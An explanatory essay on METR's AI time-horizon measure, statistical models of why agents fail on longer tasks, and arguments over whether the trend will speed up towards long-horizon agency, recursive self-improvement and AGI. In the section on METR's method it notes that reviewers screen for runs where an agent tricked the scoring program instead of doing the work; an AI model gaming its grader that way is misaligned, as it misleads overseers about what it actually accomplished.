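# Will trends in AI task performance stay straight? New abilities that could bring long-horizon agency sooner

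## What do the trend lines measure, and how straight are they?

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate (50% unless otherwise stated), measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a project led by Thomas Kwa and Ben West. METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

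Since 2024 the models have improved faster than that line. Some forecasters expect it to bend upwards again when systems gain an ability they now lack, such as reliable repair of their own mistakes or lasting memory. Others expect the line to stay straight, or to flatten as costs rise. Which of them is right affects when AI will reach long-horizon agency, the capacity to pursue a goal through many dependent steps over a long task without human correction. Going from tasks that take an eight-hour working day to tasks that take a working month of 167 hours requires between four and five doublings. That would take about two and a half years if each doubling takes seven months, and about a year and a half if each takes four.

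### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts from a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear success criterion that a computer can check. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, METR researcher David Rein describes one of the shortest tasks, which is to pick out the file most likely to hold a password from a few file names. A person needs a few seconds, and GPT-2, a model from 2019, can do it. One of the longest is to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network) have been scrambled in an unknown way. Machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently well on it.

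METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how METR times its tasks and tests AI agents on them. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. Where no reliable human time exists, METR uses an expert's estimate. The AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

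The last step is a curve. For each model METR fits a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is exactly 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Because *β* and *h* fix the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement. A model that improves only on very long tasks can flatten the curve and so lower its 80% horizon.

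The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What the number does not mean

In a January 2026 note published by METR on how readers misuse the measure, one of the paper's main authors explained that the horizon measures difficulty, expressed as the amount of consecutive human labour an AI can replace half the time. Readers most often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work alone, but agents are usually much faster than people on tasks where they succeed.

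A model's horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while its horizon on software tasks was about two hours.

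The tasks are also self-contained. Everything the agent needs comes with the instructions, and no task involves a colleague, a client or a manager whose requirements change. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do. A long task, in METR's sense, must also be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. The note calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" because most projects of that length require collaboration, which the suite doesn't include.

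### The series so far

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The first three values below predate that correction.

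| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2–8 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper bound | after |

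The value for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

The doubling times all precede the correction. Time Horizon 1.0 is the original suite.

| Period | Time Horizon 1.0 (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days, with the old estimates for models before 2023 |
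| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The correction changes these numbers only slightly. Cutting the newest horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, out of the nearly eight 89-day doublings that fit between the start of 2024 and the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The doubling time would lengthen by about four days.

On both suites, later windows give shorter doubling times, so the line is steeper at its recent end. If the whole series were straight, every window would give about the same doubling time. In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. That comparison did not include the models released since, which are the ones that suggest a bend.

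It is harder to say how much of the steepening comes from the models and how much from changes to the task set. Adding 73 tasks and removing or revising others shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because GPT-4's horizon fell by more than a third while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The treatment of the human times affects the doubling time less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, kept the tasks and varied that treatment. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. The check did not account for the possibility that the strongest professionals took on the hardest tasks. If they did, METR's times for those tasks are too short, and the true slope is steeper than the published one. In January, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight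 hours or more, so the recent end of the line depends largely on estimated times.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it by February 2025, so some of the rise in those two years probably took less improvement in ability than the same rise would have taken elsewhere on the scale.

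Over the following year, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes to 12 hours, all of it above the soft stretch. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. But using the ends of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 instead of the central estimate gives a doubling time anywhere from two months to five. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact, which was a fair conclusion on METR's figures alone.

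METR has since built longer tasks. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models' performance on work relevant to AI research and development. The new suite includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but performance lags on tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR's staff did not find any AI-designed evaluation useful.

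*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports third-hand that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a work week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. This is at least plausible, since 40 hours is 1.7 doublings above Opus 4.6's 12 hours and the two models came out about seven months apart, which implies a doubling time of about four months. But the two horizons were measured on different task suites, so the comparison can't support a firm conclusion.

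### A second line: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into one score. A straight trend on this index means a constant gain in points per year, just as a straight trend in time horizons means a constant doubling time. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

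Since then the index has risen in a nearly straight line. An article on the Russian news site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's rate since late 2024 as 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference is too small to establish that the trend has bent a second time.

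The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five index points. At 15 points a year, it would double every four months; at 8 points a year, every seven and a half months. These rates are close to METR's own figures for the recent and long-run trends, respectively. They agree partly because the five-point ratio comes from the same models. Even so, the agreement makes it less likely that the steepening since 2024, around when developers began to train models to reason at length, is a quirk of METR's task list.

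Naam wants to show how far both lines are from ordinary work. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks inside companies is about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. These horizons are some 30 to 40 times shorter than the index would predict. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise reports that the two models at the top of Epoch's index did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

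A shorter time horizon can still grow quickly. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. According to iXBT's article, OpenAI cautions that its staff may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

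### Three ways to leave a straight line

A straight trend has a simple formula. With a horizon of *H₀* today and a doubling time of *D* months, the horizon after *t* months is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

A **level shift** multiplies the horizon once without changing *D*, so the line jumps and then runs parallel to its old path. A **slope change** changes *D* to a new constant value, so the line stays straight but at a different angle. In **superexponential growth**, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the line curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

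Suppose a new ability multiplies the horizon by 8, which equals three doublings. At a doubling time of four months, the jump brings every later milestone forward by one year, and that lead stays the same however long the trend runs. At the older doubling time of seven months, the lead would have been 21 months. If the slope became steeper instead, the lead would grow every month. Each path in the table starts from the same horizon today.

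| Path | Growth after 12 months | Growth after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Straight trend: a doubling every 4 months | 8× | 64× |
| Level shift: an immediate 8×, then a doubling every 4 months | 64× | 512× |
| Slope change: a doubling every 2 months from now on | 64× | 4,096× |
| Superexponential: first doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | about 10× | about 415× |

After one year, the level shift and the slope change reach the same point, and the superexponential path is barely distinguishable from the straight one. Confidence intervals as wide as those for Opus 4.6 are too wide to distinguish 8× from 10×.

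The same data can look like a one-time jump or a lasting change in slope, depending on whether the forecaster can see a company's unreleased models. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and judged that the company's AI has improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Rodriguez summarises the findings in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of its successors). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concedes that the public models alone could also show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the old rate of progress before and after it. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit this reading, because they continue along the steeper line. However, one company's trend is not the trend of the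 whole frontier, and Naam attributes much of Anthropic's gain on the public record to catching up with its rivals.

People who expect the trend to bend upward usually expect an **unlock**, a new ability that would lengthen the tasks AI can do by more than the existing trend predicts. The argument for one relies on the inside view, which means forecasting from the causes at work. For example, if agents fail on long tasks because their mistakes accumulate, a model that learned to catch its mistakes should be able to do much longer tasks. The outside view means forecasting from the past record. Developers have introduced new abilities throughout the years since 2019, and the trend line already includes their effects, so the next one may only keep the trend going.

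Forecasters who extrapolate from past trends still have to choose which years to use. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 through 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real, and put her 80th percentile at about 40. Within weeks, with ten months of the year left, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By early March Cotra thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

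## Why do AI agents fail more often on longer tasks?

Agents could fail more often on longer tasks because their mistakes accumulate, or because a longer task is more likely to include something they can't do at all. Arguments that a new ability could bring long-horizon agency sooner usually assume the first explanation, under which making fewer mistakes would help a lot. It would help very little if the agents lack a necessary skill. The curves that METR fits to its results look much the same either way.

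### A constant risk of failure

The simplest explanation comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which for an agent is the chance of fatal failure per unit of task length, given that it has not failed yet. Task length here is the time a skilled human would need, as in METR's measure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard rate is constant, so an agent that has not yet failed is as likely to fail in the sixtieth minute of a task as in the first.

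The success curve follows in a few lines. Call the hazard *c* per minute, and divide a task of *t* minutes into *n* equal pieces. When the pieces are small, the chance of failing in any one of them is about *ct/n*, and the agent succeeds only if it survives them all:

$$P(\text{success}) = \left(1-\frac{ct}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-ct} \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

At the 50% horizon *h* this probability is one half, so *c* = ln 2 / *h*. Substituting that value gives

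$$P(\text{success}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

The horizon is therefore a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. The success rate is 71% (the square root of one half) at half the horizon, 25% at twice the horizon, and 6.25% at four times the horizon. An agent with Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours would succeed on 71% of six-hour tasks but only 6% of 48-hour tasks. Similarly, an agent that can do one day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days.

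High reliability takes much longer to reach. The length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time is ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 times the length it can complete 50% of the time, or about one sixty-ninth of it. The 99% length needs about six doublings to reach the current 50% length, which means two years if each doubling takes four months and three and a half years if each takes seven.

The formula puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon, and METR's data agreed with this fairly well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error. His curves fitted the results of six agents about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two, although he didn't formally compare them.

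People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that METR's human curve combines people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern without such corrections. Results for AI agents were later open to the same two explanations.

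### From minutes to steps

The argument also works if length means a number of steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. Setting this to one half gives the formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use for the horizon in steps:

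$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of about 69 steps, 99.5% gives 138, and 99.9% gives 693. When the error rate *ε* = 1 − *p* is small, the horizon is roughly 0.69/*ε*, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Each doubling therefore takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. The first, from 99% to 99.5%, takes half a percentage point, the second takes a quarter of a point, and the third takes an eighth. Together, they raise the horizon from 69 steps to about 550.

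This would explain a straight trend without any new abilities. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that error rates typically fall as a power law in compute, the amount of calculation used in training. If compute grows exponentially, the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, and the horizon doubles at regular intervals. A new ability would bend the trend upwards only if it made the error rate fall faster or made errors less likely to cause the whole task to fail.

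The formula is based on the assumptions that every step is equally likely to fail and that no error can be corrected. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only to derive the formula. In their own experiments, the error rate per step rose as the task went on.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

METR's data seemed to point the other way. In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted them with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when the hazard may change over time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it adds one number, *κ*, to Ord's formula:

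$$P(\text{success}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When *κ* = 1 the hazard is constant, as before, and when *κ* is above 1 it rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. When *κ* is below 1 the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in each later minute. Hamilton estimated *κ* at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and at about 0.37 for people. At *κ* = 0.6 the hazard falls by 24% each time the length doubles, and at 0.37 it falls by 35%.

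He took this as a sign that agents become more robust as they work. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI agents keep a higher background rate of random failure. Larger and more capable models had a lower hazard overall, but he found no link between a model's size and its *κ*. He concluded that developers might have to train agents to reduce their hazard over the course of a task, because scaling alone might not reduce it.

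Within days, Ord changed his mind. On 4 February he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because *κ* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as one without it. He puts the typical *κ* for AI at about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range.

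If *κ* = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. On tasks shorter than its horizon, it does worse than Ord first thought, succeeding on 63% of tasks half as long as its horizon instead of 71%. The difference is largest at high reliability. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of ten minutes, while *κ* = 0.6 implies 37 seconds.

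The data don't show which curve is right at that end. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one, and each was the better fit for seven AI models. In Ord's comparison, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's estimate. The Weibull fit for humans is plainly wrong there, because with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, *κ* = 0.37 would mean that skilled professionals are 99% reliable only on tasks lasting less than a tenth of a second.

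A few odd failures on easy tasks can also change the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The logistic curve became much steeper, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. Failures on short tasks lower *κ* in the same way. Errors in the human times flatten the curve further, and METR estimates that a fifth of individual human attempts are off by more than a factor of about three. A low *κ* may therefore partly reflect noise.

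### Easy and hard tasks together

A falling hazard curve would not show that agents recover from mistakes, even if it were measured perfectly. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Over the whole set, 42% of attempts fail in the first hour. Of the attempts still running at the start of each later hour, 23% fail in the second, 13% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The risk falls because most attempts at hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy tasks, even though the hazard within each task stays the same.

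*A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) shows that, in general, the hazard of a mixture of two exponential distributions falls towards the lower of their two rates. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his first essay, before Hamilton's analysis. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the stronger result that a Weibull curve with *κ* below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. More data of the same kind would make the curve more precise but would not distinguish between these cases.

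Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty, as GPT-5 showed by either always succeeding or always failing at many tasks near its horizon. Zhao cites figures from Nguyen and Fithian showing that, across METR's data, all of an AI model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

Zhao used these repeated attempts to test whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, succeeding twice in a row on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour version, so the horizon for two successes out of two should be half the ordinary horizon. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour of the two-hour version is safer than the first. Two one-hour successes are then harder than one two-hour success, and the two-success horizon should be less than half the ordinary one.

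It was usually more than half. When Zhao compared attempts from different batches, every 95% interval for the five leading models in METR's original data was evidence against a falling hazard. With the newer suite, Time Horizon 1.1, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

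These results weaken the case for reading *κ* as recovery, but they don't show that agents get worse as they work. The method assumes that attempts are independent, that long tasks are as varied in difficulty as short ones, and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. METR has only one length for each task, so its data can't be used to test the last assumption. Zhao leaves open whether the hazard rises or human time is only a rough guide to difficulty.

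Experiments that deliberately lengthen tasks are a more direct test, and their results so far are mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 attempts by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If its steps were independent and equally likely to fail, it would succeed on 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22%. The paper concludes that success generally falls faster than independent steps predict. However, the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, where the same calculation gives 34%. Averaging over strong and weak models can explain part of that difference, but a uniformly rising chance of failure per step doesn't fit the average well.

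Across 10,664 attempts, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell with length on every task that was not trivial for the model, but much faster on some families of tasks than on others. A task's structure appeared to matter almost as much as the model's capability. The mixture explanation requires such differences between tasks.

### The hardest part of the task

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton proposes that length causes failure only indirectly. He assumes that a longer task is more likely to contain one particularly hard subtask, and that this subtask determines the outcome. The title refers to the Bradley–Terry model, a method for rating competitors in which the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their strengths.

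Suppose a task draws *n_T* random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the AI model draws *n_M* numbers from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Every one of the *n_M* + *n_T* numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the largest belongs to the model is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T} = \frac{1}{1+t/h}$$

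The second form assumes that the number of subtasks is proportional to the task's length *t*. The horizon *h* is then the length at which the same number of draws is made for the task as for the model. This is METR's logistic curve with its slope fixed instead of estimated. On Hilton's scale, the slope should be 1.

Hilton checked that prediction against METR's original data. The slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5. The first release of GPT-4 had a slope of 0.81, o1 had 0.74 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 1.01. Most slopes were a little below 1, which he attributed to noise in the human task times. The human slope was only 0.56, so people's success rates again fell less on long tasks than AI's did.

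The table compares the three curves. Hilton's curve is close to the Weibull curve at the task lengths METR can measure well, but far from it at 99% reliability.

| Account | Success at half the horizon | At twice the horizon | At four times the horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 71% | 25% | 6% | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 63% | 35% | 20% | 37 seconds |
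| Hardest subtask | 67% | 33% | 20% | 7 minutes |

A good fit to Hilton's curve would not prove his explanation either, because Zhao showed that tasks can produce exactly the same curve if each has a constant hazard but the hazard differs between tasks. Hilton says both accounts are incomplete. The constant-hazard account leaves out recovery from small errors, and his own leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one.

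In reply, Ord suggested treating a task as a series of challenges, each with its own chance of success, and multiplying the chances together. If the chances are all equal, the result is his constant hazard. If one is far lower than the rest, the hardest challenge mostly determines whether the agent completes the task. Hilton thought a combined account would be better in principle, but that METR's data were too noisy to estimate the extra quantities.

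### When one step affects the next

Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute has fitted a more general account, which also drops the assumption that steps are independent. In a talk, Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, divided a task into *n* necessary steps and defined *π_i* as the chance of doing step *i* well enough, given that the agent has done all the earlier ones well enough. The chain rule of probability makes the success rate the product of these chances:

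$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(-\ln \pi_i)\right)$$

−ln *π_i* is the step's surprisal, which is near zero for a step the agent almost always gets right and large for one it usually gets wrong. A step with a 99% chance of success has a surprisal of 0.01, while a step with a 50% chance has a surprisal of 0.69. One step at 50% therefore reduces the chance of completing the task as much as 69 steps at 99%. The sum can be large because a task has many steps or because it has one very hard step, so the formula covers both Ord's explanation and Hilton's.

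Ududec then assumed that the sum grows roughly as a power of the task's length, *n^α*, with adjustments for the AI model and the task. If *α* is 1, each extra step adds the same risk. If it is below 1, steps become safer as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, they become riskier. Without the adjustments, this is Hamilton's Weibull curve, with *α* in place of *κ*.

When Ududec subtracted METR's predicted success rates from the real ones, he found that certain groups of AI models did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. This pattern disappeared when he used his own fit instead. A similar pattern among groups of tasks remained, and he did not know why. The remaining pattern suggests that some tasks share a source of difficulty that neither their length nor his adjustments capture.

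### What a new ability would have to change

Suppose a new ability halves the hazard at every point, for example because the agent repairs half of the mistakes that used to be fatal. In Forethought's edition of Ord's first essay (2025), Ord adds that cutting the hazard by some factor lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. That is correct for a constant hazard but not in general. If the hazard falls during a task, the extra length is safer than the part before it, so the same improvement buys more of it. If the hazard rises, it buys less. When the hazard within a task follows a Weibull shape *k*, halving it multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/*k*):

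| Hazard within each task | Shape *k* | Effect of halving the hazard on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, as in a literal reading of Ord's figure for AI | 0.6 | 3.2× |
| Constant | 1 | 2× |
| Rises, as the four-success result would imply | about 1.6 | 1.5× |

All three cases can produce the same success curve, given the right mix of easy and hard tasks. At a doubling time of four months, the gain equals nearly seven months of progress in the top row and about two and a half in the bottom row. A forecaster who takes Hamilton's fit as evidence that agents recover from errors could therefore greatly overestimate what better error repair would add.

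If success depends only on whether the agent can do the hardest subtask, making fewer mistakes on the easy parts won't lengthen its horizon. A new ability would have to raise the difficulty of the hardest thing the agent can do, which is *n_M* in Hilton's formula. Doubling *n_M* doubles the horizon. Checking its work might still help an agent if it could then try several approaches to the hard part, but it would help little if the agent lacked the knowledge to recognise a good one.

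Several findings suggest that tasks can be hard for agents for reasons other than length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left some benchmarks out of its main analysis because the time people needed for a task barely predicted whether AI would succeed at it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well agents operate ordinary computer programs, found that 44% of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for agents. Agents did use more steps on tasks that took people longer, but perception and interaction also made many short tasks hard. It isn't clear what else makes a task difficult. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* compared various properties of METR's tasks with how hard AI found them, and ended up more doubtful that simple, measurable properties can describe what AI is good at.

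In *Beyond pass@1*, agents often failed on long tasks before they had time to accumulate many mistakes. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. The paper attributes this to earlier errors raising the chance of later ones, but it seems more likely that the long tasks were harder from the start, or that the agents handled their longer instructions badly.

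A cleaner test would add length without adding difficulty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) proposes joining several independent tasks into one workflow and measuring its length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. A simple task then doesn't count as long just because an agent keeps failing at it and takes 50 actions. Comparing success on the joined task with success on its parts would show how much failure comes from length alone. But this test would leave out much of what makes METR's long tasks long, since each is a single connected piece of work.

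A new ability could also change the shape of the curve, as Hamilton hoped, so that agents' success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. METR's headline number, the 50% horizon, might not reflect such a change. If an agent's *κ* fell from 0.6 to 0.37, the human value, while its 50% horizon stayed at 12 hours, its success rate on 48-hour tasks would rise from 20% to 31%, and it would do slightly worse on six-hour tasks. There is little sign that this has begun. When METR tested different curves on tasks withheld from the fit, giving every AI model the same slope produced the best predictions, so any differences in shape between older and newer models are too small or too noisy to improve them. The abilities that developers have added so far have mostly moved the whole curve towards longer tasks.

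## Must the trend eventually speed up?

Two general arguments for superexponential growth don't depend on any particular new ability. The first is that an AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which a straight trend never reaches. The second is that if ten-day tasks need few skills beyond those needed for one-day tasks, later doublings of the time horizon should take less time. The first argument depends heavily on how one defines the horizon, and it gives no date for the speed-up. The second is more useful for forecasting, but it relies on intuitions about human work that may not apply to AI.

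### A horizon with no upper limit

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, made the first argument in March 2025, in a comment on METR's original results. He imagined AIs that could do tasks that take professionals ten years, with nearly 100% reliability. On a straight trend, those AIs might still be unable to do tasks that take 160 years. That would require four more doublings, which could take another two years. Kokotajlo found this implausible. He expected AI to go at some point from doing tasks up to a certain length to doing tasks of any length. He suggested that each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last. In a quick calculation, he and his colleague Eli Lifland used that figure to estimate that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do anything a human professional can, would arrive in 2028.

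METR gave a more careful version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). If an AGI has a success rate of at least X% on all the tasks that expert humans can complete, its X% time horizon is infinite, because its success rate never falls below X%, however long the task. Length alone doesn't stop such an AI, though there may still be tasks it can't do. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential, and the horizon must rise without limit as the system's release date approaches.

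The mathematical step is sound, because a horizon that grows exponentially is still finite on every date. The two premises left to test are that an AI of this kind will arrive and that its horizon would be infinite.

A sceptic can reject the premise that AI will eventually match people at tasks of every length. If it can do so only by leaving the straight trend, one could equally conclude that it won't on the present path. The argument also gives nobody a reason to expect AGI sooner, as one commenter pointed out in reply to Kokotajlo. Someone who thought that a straight trend would lead to AGI at a horizon of, say, ten years now has a further milestone to wait for, and should expect AGI later. Someone who already expected AGI by 2030 for other reasons has learned only that the line must curve before then. To bring a forecast forward, one needs a separate cause of faster progress. Hilton,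 who proposed the hardest-subtask account of failure, thinks there probably will be one, because AI will speed up AI research.

Even someone who accepts both premises can infer little about the next few years, because the horizon could double every four months until shortly before AGI and then jump. Lifland admits this is conceivable, but his best guess is that the speed-up would become noticeable earlier.

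The jump might also reflect the measure more than the AI. Suppose somebody had rated the best chess programs by how many seconds per move a grandmaster needed to beat them. The number would have risen steadily until shortly after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. It would then have become infinite, because no amount of time would have been enough. A direct measure of playing strength would have shown nothing unusual at that point. Lifland similarly expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to keep rising in a straight line as developers put more computing power and better algorithms into training, even if the time horizon curves upwards. Each doubling of the horizon would then take fewer index points than the five or so it has taken so far.

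### Would the horizon really be infinite?

Hilton objects that almost any complex system has some chance of error, even if that chance is too small to measure. If an AI succeeds on 99% of tasks that take a million years, it should succeed on fewer than 99% of tasks that take ten million years. It would have about a 90% chance of completing ten of the million-year tasks in a row, and Hilton expects a typical ten-million-year task to be harder than that.

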